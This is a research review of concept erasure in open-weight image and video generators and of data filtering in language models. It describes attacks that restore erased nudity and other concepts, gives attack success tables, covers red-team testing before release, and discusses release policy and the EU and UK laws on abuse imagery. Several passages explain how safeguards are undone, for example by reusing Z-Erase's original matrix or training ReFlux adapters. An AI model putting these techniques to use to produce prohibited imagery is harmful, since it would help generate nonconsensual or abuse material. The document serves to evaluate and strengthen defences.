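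They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defences added after training had failed within several hundred. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful topics. Harmless fine-tuning similarly brought back celebrities that ESD had erased.

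The team also kept the weights fixed and ran a search that changed the model's internal activations until it answered a set of sample questions correctly. This attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to score each answer without seeing the others. The team therefore suspects the search found a trick for multiple-choice tests rather than the missing facts.

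The filtered models still performed well when the team put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the team fine-tuned the models and then gave them such a passage.

Later studies qualify how durable the protection is. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tested removing individual words and whole documents from the training data. For the largest, 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing words made training on medical text 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. The advantage was smaller under later fine-tuning. Undoing word removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a method that makes a finished model forget, and undoing document removal took only 1.5 times as many.

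In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered medical documents out of the training data and measured how well the model predicted medical articles. After only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, a filtered model with one billion parameters predicted them as well as an unfiltered one. When they also used some of the removed documents for gradient ascent throughout training, reaching that level took 2.1 million tokens.

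These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the models are smaller, but probably more because the tests differ. A model can learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical articles from a fairly small sample, but it needs specific facts to answer questions.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering gave little lasting protection in models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data selectively weakened the models, especially the larger ones, but fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. They also estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available.

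### Why pictures are easier to put back

The main difference between visual concepts and biology is what the fine-tuning data must supply. Two hundred pictures of Sprigatito show its shape, colours and face again and again, and the network can already draw fur, light and glasses. An attacker can find pictures of most visual concepts with a search engine. In biology, learning one fact does not teach a model the next, so an attacker needs text that covers all of them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The text they used for fine-tuning came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

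The damage from missed examples also depends on how many examples contain the same fact or concept. Suppose a filter catches each relevant document with a probability of 94%, independently of the others. It removes a fact completely 94% of the time if one document contains it, 54% if ten do, and 5% if fifty do, so rare facts will mostly disappear. But CC3M contained an estimated 160,000 pictures of children, which all help to teach the same concept, and the 9,800 that the filter missed were enough for the model to learn it.

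This explanation also fits the pattern across language models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up or relearn from almost anything. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and reaches a similar view. Filtering has held up best when developers removed an entire field of science. It has failed for toxicity and for some narrow scientific topics, and one team found it ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model.

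If this explanation is right, how well filtering protects an image generator should depend on the concept. A few pictures can easily show a parachute, a cartoon character or a painter's style. Accurate wiring diagrams for thousands of different machines would require many separate facts, so they would be closer to the biology case. The image experiments described here tested only concepts that people can recognize at a glance.

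## Evidence from newer architectures and released models

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and new erasure methods still target its design. For example, the GRACE adapters that Gong and colleagues published in September 2026 attach to a U-Net, the type of denoising network that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses. Transformers have since largely replaced U-Nets. Newer open-weight generators also use different text encoders and connect text to images differently, and both erasure methods and attacks depend on those parts. At least two searches also work on transformers. RevAm recovered concepts from erased Flux models by correcting the sampling path, and TINA+ recovered parachutes from PixArt.

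### Attacks on erased Flux models

In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks on erased versions of FLUX.1 [dev]. This model reads prompts with T5, a Google language model whose embeddings depend heavily on the whole sentence. Ring-A-Bell, which searches for a prompt along a concept's direction in embedding space, works less well with T5 than with CLIP. The team computed the direction for nudity from 50 pairs of prompts and looked up the nearest words in each encoder's vocabulary. The nearest words were synonyms with CLIP, but with T5 they included "matter", "taking" and "according".

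T5 also outputs up to 256 × 4,096 numbers, about 18 times as many as CLIP's 77 × 768, so a gradient-based prompt search on Flux takes more than 20 minutes per prompt.

Flux has no separate cross-attention layers. It puts words and image positions through one joint attention calculation, and Jiang and colleagues found that erasure methods on Flux all end up reducing the attention paid to the concept's words. Their attack, ReFlux, raises it again. ReFlux is a form of fine-tuning, not inference-time optimization. It trains a 3.57-megabyte LoRA for 200 steps, partly by reducing

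$$-\sum_{i\in\text{concept}}A_i+\lambda_1\lVert A\rVert_2^2-\lambda_2H(A)$$

where $A_i$ is the attention paid to word $i$ and $H(A)$ is higher when attention is spread more evenly. With the first term alone, attention grew out of control and ruined the pictures. The other two terms keep it small and spread out.

A second loss, much like ESD-Attack, uses ESD's training target with the sign reversed. Here too, it is unclear which model supplies the target. Jiang and colleagues write only that the velocities come from "the original parameters", which could mean the model before erasure or the erased model before the attack. A third loss protects the layout and unrelated content.

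The table gives the percentage of 109 prompts that produced nudity. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for Flux, ConceptPrune switches off selected neurons, and EAP combines adversarial training with protection for other concepts.

| Model | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 [dev] | 44.0 | 40.4 | 100 | 100 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1 | 11.9 | 64.2 | 72.5 |
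| ESD (two versions) | 14.7–21.1 | 11.0–18.3 | 70.6–76.1 | 86.2–89.9 |
| EraseAnything | 29.4 | 29.4 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| MACE | 30.3 | 32.1 | 79.8 | 85.3 |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.1 | 27.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 |
| EAP | 44.0 | 35.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that prompt attacks often fail on Flux, but these figures support that conclusion only for Ring-A-Bell. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts using the erased model itself, averaged 79.6% across the seven erased models, compared with 87.0% for ReFlux.

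Some of this success does not come from undoing an erasure. UnlearnDiffAtk raised the original model's nudity rate from 44% to 100%, so it makes nudity more likely in any version of Flux. EAP had not reduced the rate on plain prompts, so there was nothing to undo. It is better to compare the attacked models with the original under the same attack, where even ConceptPrune prevented only about a third of successes.

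Results for objects were similar, with UnlearnDiffAtk reaching 98.6% against Ablating Concepts and 92.8% against EraseAnything. Van Gogh's style was much harder to recover. A classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 2% to 24% of images after UnlearnDiffAtk and 4% to 20% after ReFlux, depending on the erasure method. Without the original model's score, it is unclear whether the erasures worked or whether this classifier rarely recognizes Flux's Van Gogh-style images even before erasure.

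As on Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning saves time when there are many prompts to attack. UnlearnDiffAtk would take more than 33 hours to attack 100 prompts. ReFlux is trained once and then takes about 50 minutes to generate 100 images.

### Generators that process words and pictures with the same weights

Z-Image Turbo, a six-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory, merges text and image more fully than Flux. It treats the words and the image positions as one sequence and applies the same matrices to both. When Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned these matrices with earlier erasure methods in *Z-Erase*, the model produced only noise, because every change to how it processed a word also changed how it processed the image.

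A simpler approach is to find the concept's word in the prompt and set the attention it receives to zero. This works when the word is spelled correctly, but a misspelling can bring the concept back, as "Eiffle" did for the Eiffel Tower.

Z-Erase instead adds a LoRA that applies only to the text. If $H_{\text{img}}$ and $H_{\text{txt}}$ are the activations for image positions and words, and $W$ is one of the shared matrices, the edited layer computes

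$$H'_{\text{img}}=H_{\text{img}}W,\qquad H'_{\text{txt}}=H_{\text{txt}}(W+\Delta W)$$

Training combines ESD's loss, computed on velocities, with a penalty on attention to the concept's words. It also adjusts the weight of a preservation loss, raising it whenever other content starts to degrade.

Z-Erase reduced detections of nudity on 4,703 prompts from 649 for the original model to 161, and the FID hardly changed, from 26.3 to 26.5. UCE, adapted to the same framework, left 157 detections but raised the FID to 38.4. The two versions of ESD left 362 and 381 detections. Z-Erase did less well on other concepts. A CLIP-based recognition score fell from 33.9 to 23.5 for erased celebrities and only from 24.7 to 23.1 for objects and other entities.

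In a separate test with 285 prompts, Ring-A-Bell raised Z-Erase's nudity rate from 10.5% to 24.9%. With the zero-attention trick, the rate rose from 21.8% to 82.8%, close to the original model's 92.6%. The team also tried UnlearnDiffAtk and ReFlux, but these tests didn't include a search for a starting noise, which would bypass the text that Z-Erase edits.

The formula has a more basic weakness in an open-weight release. The model still uses the old matrix $W$ for the image positions, so the published model has to include it. Anyone who applies $W$ to the words as well recovers the original model exactly, without search or training. A developer could prevent this only by also changing how the model processes images, which is what caused the collapse.

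### Erasure in video generators

Image erasure methods transfer poorly to video generators, which denoise many frames together. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods designed for earlier models often fail on newer image and video transformers. The clearest measurements come from *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, October 2026), a video erasure method unrelated to the 2025 paper of the same name. The method erased ten kinds of object at once from the smaller version of Wan 2.1, Alibaba's open-weight video generator. The paper measures erasure for nine of them, leaving out the tench because the original model draws it as a duck.

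The table shows how strongly an image classifier recognized the erased objects, averaged over all frames. FVD is the video counterpart of FID, and lower is better.

| Method | Recognition of erased objects (%) | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Original Wan 2.1 | 77.8 | 147.3 |
| FADE | 4.9 | 158.8 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5 | 203.4 |
| MACE | 54.0 | 210.1 |
| ESD-u | 63.5 | 253.9 |
| ESD-x | 66.4 | 220.7 |
| UCE | 71.6 | 181.2 |

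UCE, ESD and MACE had nearly eliminated such objects from the images Stable Diffusion generated from plain prompts. In this test, they damaged the videos and left most of the concept in place. The team that ran the test was presenting a competing method and applied the older ones without adapting them, so adapted versions may work better.

Averages can also hide a failure specific to video. If a parachute appears in four of a clip's 81 frames, the average is only about 5%, but a viewer will still see it. The FADE team therefore also measures

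$$\max_f s_f-\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}s_f$$

where $s_f$ is the classifier's confidence in frame $f$ and $F$ is the number of frames. When they removed the part of FADE that varies its correction between frames, the average changed only from 4.9% to 4.2%, but this gap rose from 2.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

Many of the stronger video methods don't change the model's weights or depend on extra code. *VideoEraser* (2025) needs no training and works during generation. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) chooses which layers to intervene in for each concept, also without updating the weights. *CleanVideo* (2026) adjusts its intervention to the prompt, the noise level and the developing video.

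FADE edits the attention weights, but at each denoising step it blends the edited matrices with the original ones, so a release would have to include both. It also adds a separate adapter for each concept, which a router switches on when the prompt resembles that concept. Anyone running the model could use the original matrices and leave out the adapters. If a developer published only the edited matrices, the concepts would still be largely visible, according to the FADE paper.

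In FADE's robustness tests, existing prompt attacks produced nudity in 7% to 32% of cases, compared with 52% to 93% for the original model. The tests did not include attacks designed to fool the router.

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, ran an embedding search on erased video models with the weights frozen. Their objective extends textual inversion:

$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,v)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert\hat z_0(v)-z_0\rVert_2^2$$

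Here $v$ is the learned embedding, $z_0$ is the latent of an example video, and $\hat z_0(v)$ is the finished latent that the model predicts from the noisy one. Without the second term, a search for an erased dog might produce an embedding for the grass and leashes that often appear with dogs instead. The example videos came from the original model, and each search took three to ten hours on a high-end GPU.

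The table gives nudity rates in percent before and after the search. SAFREE steers the model during generation. T2VUnlearning trains a LoRA and is the only one of the three methods that edits the weights.

| Model | Original | Negative prompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8 → 56.2 | 35.2 → 56.2 | 19.6 → 28.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1 → 61.8 | 38.5 → 58.3 | 11.1 → 12.4 |
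| Wan 2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1 → 65.3 | 45.8 → 51.7 | 18.6 → 31.3 |

The weight edit held up much better than the other two. On CogVideoX-2B, the search raised recognition of objects erased with T2VUnlearning from 7.4% to only 10.3%, compared with 56.2% for the original model. Recognition of parachutes rose from 8.8% to 16.8%. Concept Inversion, a similar search, had restored about two thirds of the original performance in edited versions of Stable Diffusion.

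It is too early to conclude that erasure works better on video. The search may be weaker on such large models, and neither PROBE nor FADE tested a search over starting noise. It is also unclear how well T2VUnlearning erases concepts. In the FADE experiments on Wan 2.1, it reduced object recognition only from 77.8% to 65.7%, perhaps because it had to erase all the objects from one model.

Xie and colleagues argue that whatever their search recovers must come from the frozen weights. This inference needs the same negative control as the image attacks, especially because PROBE learns five words by default, so it can supply a fuller description of the concept than a one-word search.

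### What developers do before release

Researchers created the erased models in these experiments themselves. Among commercial developers, Black Forest Labs gives a detailed account of safety tuning in published weights. It filters sexual material from the training data and then fine-tunes its FLUX.2 models in several rounds. According to the model card for FLUX.2 [dev], this tuning works by "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model", which is also the aim of concept erasure. The company doesn't disclose the training objective, so it's unclear from the card whether the method resembles ESD, preference tuning or something else. The company describes the same approach in the card for the much smaller *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*.

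Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports tests by Cinder, an outside firm that the company hired to attack the models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, to try to produce nonconsensual sexual images of real people or sexual images of minors. People classified the outputs. The five released FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, including models from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The safety tuning had reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints.

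The company's chart compares each model with the worst one tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, and its written results are also relative. But the absolute failure rate determines how many tries someone would need to get past a model's safeguards. Using invented figures, if one model failed on 20% of prompts and another on 2%, a 95% chance of at least one failure would take 14 independent tries with the first and 149 with the second. The lower rate is a real improvement, but at nine seconds an image, 149 tries take only about 22 minutes.

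Cinder's attacks were direct requests, disguised wording, combinations of individually harmless features, and edits to uploaded pictures, all of which a customer of a hosted service could also try. The company's description mentions no gradient search for a prompt, embedding or starting noise. The company also acknowledges that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning with LoRA. It expects its tuning to make such changes harder but gives no measurement of how much.

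None of the searches described so far used FLUX.2. The closest outside test is in the first row of the earlier Flux table, where UnlearnDiffAtk raised the nudity rate of the unmodified FLUX.1 [dev] from 44% to 100%. That result cannot be applied directly to FLUX.2, because FLUX.1 [dev] is a generation older and ordinary adult nudity is a broader target than the content Cinder looked for.

Outsiders could run a proper test. The company lists only tuned models among its FLUX.2 releases, so researchers would have no untuned copy to use as a guide, but UnlearnDiffAtk, Concept Inversion and Recall require only the released weights and example pictures. Researchers could use lawful stand-ins for illegal content, as Creţu and colleagues did.

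Several other released models can produce nudity without a search. The original Z-Image Turbo did so for 83% of the 285 plain prompts in the Z-Erase experiments. Xie and colleagues measured 56% for CogVideoX and 67% for Wan 2.2. These prompts were chosen to elicit nudity, and a developer may have decided to allow adult nudity while trying to prevent illegal material. The figures therefore do not establish what safety work the developers did.

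New releases also make fine-tuning easier. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduced a 5.6-billion-parameter model with a base version advertised as "built for fine-tuning". Two widely available software tools supported LoRA training on the day of release, and a compressed version generates images on consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. Cinder's tests of FLUX.2, the model's predecessor, did not cover fine-tuning.

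### What is known about misuse

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), a research review backed by some 30 countries, concludes that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also cites analyses that found many open-weight models fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. This evidence suggests that misusers mostly change the weights or use models that others have changed, but it includes no comparable finding about searches for embeddings or starting noise.

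After releasing a model, Black Forest Labs monitors for misuse by developers and on its own hosted services, and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. It also relies on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share models, to remove LoRA files intended for making sexual images of real people.

People also very often modify models for legitimate reasons, so counts of modified models are hard to interpret. Hugging Face's page for FLUX.2 [dev] listed 16 adapters, 19 fine-tuned versions and about 223,000 downloads in a month. These figures don't show what the variants do, and they exclude variants that people share privately or never share.

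Input searches are harder to observe than modified models. Investigators can download and test a shared LoRA, but a starting noise may exist only on one person's computer, and the finished picture may not show how its maker found it. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses these searches.

A simpler reason to expect few cases, however, is that many popular open-weight models never had the relevant concepts erased, so their users have had no erasure to get around. Fine-tuning can also teach a model the face of a private individual who never appeared in its training data, which doesn't involve recovering an erased concept. Current misuse therefore can't show how people would respond if strong erasure became standard. They might turn to input searches, fine-tune the erased models, or keep using older models they have already downloaded.

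## What the evidence means for open-weight release policy

A company that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not withdraw or repair the copies people already had.

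Attacks on erased models also keep improving after release. A developer who released an ESD model in 2023, before Concept Inversion and the starting-noise attacks appeared, could later publish a better-erased version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

### Whether erasure should count at all

The strictest view is that a release decision should ignore erasure and assess the model as if it could still draw everything it learned. Anyone with the weights can retrain them and share the result, and the developer can't take them back. Creţu and colleagues come close to this view, although they wrote about filtering training data. They would call a model secure against a particular attacker if

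$$t_1+t_2\,Q_\alpha\ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time to generate and check one image, $Q_\alpha$ is the number of tries needed for a chosen chance of success, and $t_{\max}$ is how long the protection should last. For open weights, the proposed goal is for $t_1$ alone to be close to $t_{\max}$.

Fine-tuning can undo ESD and UCE in minutes. Results are similar for language models, where fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse current unlearning techniques, according to Bengio and colleagues.

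However, this standard assumes an attacker who has the weights and wants to defeat the erasure. Many people will use an open-weight model through another company's website that only lets them type prompts. For them, an erasure in the weights works as it would in any hosted service. Ignoring erasure completely would treat erased and unerased releases as equivalent, even though these users would get different pictures from them. The standard is also partly a precaution, because researchers have not measured how long it takes to retrain the erasures that best resist searches, such as STEREO and VisualErase.

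### Accidents, casual misuse and layered defences

Others consider erasure worthwhile because it prevents accidents, discourages casual misuse and makes deliberate misuse harder. Casper and colleagues argue that no single safeguard for open weights is perfect, but that safeguards can substantially reduce risk when combined. Black Forest Labs acts on a similar view when it tunes its models before releasing them.

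The experiments best support the claim that erasure prevents accidental nudity, since ESD and EraseFlow removed most of the nudity that plain prompts had produced. Users who don't want nude pictures won't search for embeddings that produce them. But harmless fine-tuning, even on pictures of a dog, can undo some of this protection. A developer who claims to prevent accidental nudity should therefore also test the model after ordinary customization.

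The argument that erasure deters attackers by adding work is weaker, because only the first attacker has to do that work. If someone spends ten hours restoring a concept and 1,000 people download the resulting LoRA file, the work comes to 36 seconds per person. Erasure can still discourage people who don't know where to find such files or don't want to look for them.

Developers often combine several safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. A hosted service might have an erased model, a filter on its outputs and staff who look for misuse. If each independently stopped 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 would get through. Someone who runs the same model at home can delete the filter, and no staff are watching. With only the erasure left, one attempt in ten would get through, even before the person tries to retrain the model. A developer therefore cannot use the failure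 rate of its hosted service as evidence about the weights it publishes.

### Risk compared with models already public

A third view is that the decision should depend on how much harm the new model would add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others set out this approach, known as marginal risk, in 2024. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used it the same year when it advised against restricting open weights for the time being. If $H$ is the expected harm from a set of available tools, the marginal risk is

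$$\Delta=H(\text{existing tools and the new model})-H(\text{existing tools})$$

By this measure, publishing a poorly erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 adds almost nothing, because the original is already public.

Testers could estimate a new generator's marginal risk by fine-tuning it and the best older model on the same pictures, then comparing the realism of the results and the time required. A new model whose erasure fails under every attack might still be no more useful for abuse than its predecessors, while one whose erasure resists most attacks might be more dangerous once retrained because it renders faces and lighting better. None of the experiments on erased models makes this comparison. Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 compared it with other public models, but only before anyone had modified them.

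Judging each release by its marginal risk can also hide a cumulative increase. If ten releases each raise total harm by 5%, every one looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. An assessor could avoid this by comparing all new models with those available on a fixed date. Developers also affect one another's baselines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The second company could then argue that its own release would add little risk.

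Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. People who make abuse imagery mostly use modified open-weight generators. Capable tools are therefore already available, which may limit the risk a new release adds, but new open-weight models are also likely to attract the same users.

### Openness with penalties for misuse

Some supporters of open release argue that its benefits outweigh the remaining misuse, and that the law should punish people who misuse a model, not its developer. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues described Meta and Mistral as strongly committed to open weights, though we can't infer either company's view on legal liability from that commitment.

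The economic evidence for the benefits of open weights is indirect, because the available figures don't measure open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of national output in the long run. Research on erasure is a more direct example, since Pham, Lu, Xiang and their colleagues needed the weights to find out how erasures fail. Giving vetted researchers access would preserve part of this benefit, but people outside the chosen institutions would lose it.

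Punishment alone is hard to rely on because someone can search for an embedding or a starting noise on a home computer without leaving any record for the developer or the police. Licence terms are even harder to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Criminal law is a stronger deterrent than a licence, but it usually takes effect after someone has made or shared an illegal picture.

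The experiments cannot measure the value of openness or how many people a prison sentence deters. Policy can combine penalties for users with safeguards by developers. The weaker the safeguards are against a determined person, the more protection depends on penalties and on removing harmful material.

### Tampering tests with a stated budget

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety, with different levels of access for different models. They wrote mainly about general-purpose models that might help people create pathogens or carry out cyberattacks. The same principle can apply to image generators if the tests cover the harms those models cause.

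Developers can test an open-weight model's safeguards by attacking the weights before publishing them. In a review of technical reports from late 2025, Casper and colleagues found that only one of ten widely used language model families, gpt-oss, reported a test with adversarial fine-tuning. None of the reports for six families of image and video generators described tampering tests or training to resist tampering. The reports for FLUX and Wan mentioned safety-related data curation in one to three sentences, and the other four did not mention it. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have done work that they did not report.

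A result such as "the erasure survived fine-tuning" means little without details of the number of training steps and example pictures, the hardware, the time, and whether the attacker has the original model. Developers of defences for language models often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more. Casper and colleagues write that when other teams tested such defences, the best withstood only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

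An attack can also fail because of small choices, such as the learning rate or the training pictures used in fine-tuning, so testers need to try several settings before they conclude that a defence works. They should also try modifications other than fine-tuning, such as merging the model with another one, removing some of its weights or storing the weights at lower precision.

Tests of image generators should start with the easiest changes. If a developer has edited only the text encoder, testers should replace it with the public original. They should also leave out any adapters and run the model with ordinary sampling code. These checks take minutes and would expose weaknesses in several published defences that did well against much more demanding attacks.

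### Data curation and staged access

Leaving a concept out of the training data avoids having to erase it later, but it does not stop someone from adding the concept back if a few pictures can convey it. Filtering can still help with hosted services and accidental outputs, and it can take little computing. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, although it removed many harmless documents.

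Outsiders usually cannot check whether a developer filtered its training data. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs of training that might one day let a company prove it excluded certain material without publishing the dataset. These proofs currently take far too much computing for models with billions of weights.

Staged release delays publishing the weights, which can't be undone. A developer can first offer the model through a hosted service, watch how people use it and fix problems. For riskier models, Özcan and colleagues suggest limiting downloads to verified researchers, as some biomedical databases do, or letting people experiment in a controlled environment without access to the weights.

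The hosted stage can reveal dangerous prompts, but customers who can only enter text prompts will not discover that a learned embedding or a chosen starting noise defeats the erasure. Some testers therefore need the weights during that stage. Even if downloads are restricted, a single leaked copy has the same effect as a public release.

In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers on their own computers, and the developer runs the rest on a server. Users then couldn't calculate gradients through the whole network, as most of the searches described earlier require. But with a diffusion model, the user's computer would have to contact the server at every denoising step. With 50 steps and a delay of 0.1 seconds each time, an image would take five seconds longer. Casper and colleagues also warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.

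Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, is even further from practical use. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion. None of these arrangements is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model on their own. They are mainly useful as a stage before an open-weight release, or as a substitute for it if testing goes badly.

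### Provenance tools and hosting sites

Provenance tools help trace where a model came from. A developer can place a watermark in the weights, or an investigator can compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. These methods could help a hosting site recognize new copies of a model it has removed.

Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can currently make many watermarks undetectable. Comparing models on a large site also takes a lot of computation. Checking every pair among 2,000 models takes about two million comparisons, and Hugging Face hosts far more models than that. Casper and colleagues add that current methods mostly assume a model has a single parent, but people often merge several.

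Marking images serves a different purpose, which is to make AI-generated content detectable. The EU AI Act requires this of providers, and those with systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). If the sampling code adds the mark after generation, someone with the weights can remove that code as easily as a safety filter.

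Hosting sites can do more against shared LoRA files than against private searches. They can act on complaints and remove files made for abuse, which would make it harder for casual users to use someone else's work. Casper and colleagues report that platforms still struggle to find models that violate their rules. A file's name and description may be harmless, and testing every upload by generating pictures would be expensive. Removal also does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

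### The law in late 2026

The most relevant rule for weight-level safeguards is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added two bans to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

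A provider violates the bans if it offers a system intended to make such material. It also violates them if all of the following are true:

- the system's design or abilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result;
- getting that result does not require "significant technical modification";
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The explanatory part of the European Union regulation lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training and content filters. Data cleaning and refusal training affect the weights, so weight-level safeguards can count. Concept erasure is not listed, but the list gives only examples. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of generating the material. A low score on plain prompts would be some evidence of such a reduction, but the assessment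 must also cover foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant technical modification, which the regulation does not define. Typing a different prompt clearly isn't one, and deleting a filter with one line of code probably isn't either. Retraining a model for several hours might be. Loading someone else's LoRA is harder to classify, because it changes the weights but takes only a moment. If courts decide that loading a LoRA is not significant, an erasure that a small public file can reverse may be inadequate. Otherwise, developers may need to protect only against prompts and other inputs.

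The AI Act's bans on prohibited practices apply to open-source systems, even though the Act exempts many of them from its other rules. But the Act distinguishes between a model and a complete system, so a company that publishes only a weights file might argue that it has not put a system on the market. The explanatory text mentions open-source releases when it discusses what corrections are reasonable, which suggests that lawmakers expected the bans to cover at least some of them.

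The bans also apply to deployers who use a system to create the prohibited material. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Ordinary criminal law matters more for them.

Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which can include image generators. Providers of openly licensed models can avoid some of these duties if the model is free and not in the highest-risk category, according to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. People who modify a model may become providers themselves, particularly if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train, a third would be 50,000 GPU-hours. Someone who restores an erased concept in a few minutes would use far less.

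In the United Kingdom, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying something "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition includes programs and "information in electronic form", so it could cover a LoRA file and apparently also a learned embedding or a saved starting noise. An ordinary image generator does not seem to qualify merely because its concept erasure is weak and someone could misuse it. The text does not mention safeguards in the weights.

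A hosting site is not liable for a user's file if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it after finding out. This rule encourages sites to respond to reports but does not require them to test every upload. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. These provisions did not take effect when the Act became law, and the official text still marks them as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

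The Act also covers tools for making intimate images of adults without their consent. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), the government described this as a ban on "nudification tools". Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that this ban, too, applies to programs, services and electronic information made or adapted for the purpose.

Testing whether a model can produce illegal material can itself be a crime if the model produces it. In a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a supporter of the new rules said this prevented companies from checking their models properly. The Act now lets the government authorize testers under strict conditions. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can permit organizations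 to possess abuse-image generators to find out what the models can do. The EU bans also allow such tests where national law permits them. Without authorization, researchers have to test with harmless substitutes for the illegal material.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms covered by the Act have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not regulate the release of image generators or give developers credit for erasing nudity from a model. Of the three systems, only the EU's makes a developer's liability depend on how good its safeguards are.

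### A release claim that others could check

Özcan and colleagues recommend safety cases, structured arguments that link a precise claim about a model to evidence for it. Suppose a developer has erased parachutes from a generator and wants to publish it. No one could verify that the model cannot generate parachutes, but the developer could test the invented claim below.

| Part of the claim | What the developer states |
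|---|---|
| Concept | A recognizable parachute, in any style |
| Model | One identified set of files, including the text encoder |
| Attacker's access | All released files, 30 photographs of parachutes and any public model, but not the model before erasure |
| Attacks | Searches for a prompt, an embedding, a starting noise or a sampling path, with fixed weights |
| Budget | 24 hours per run on one consumer graphics card |
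| A successful run | Human raters see a parachute in at least 10 of 100 images, not counting copies of the photographs |
| Success rate | At most 5% of runs for each type of search |
| Evidence | No successes in 86 runs of each type |
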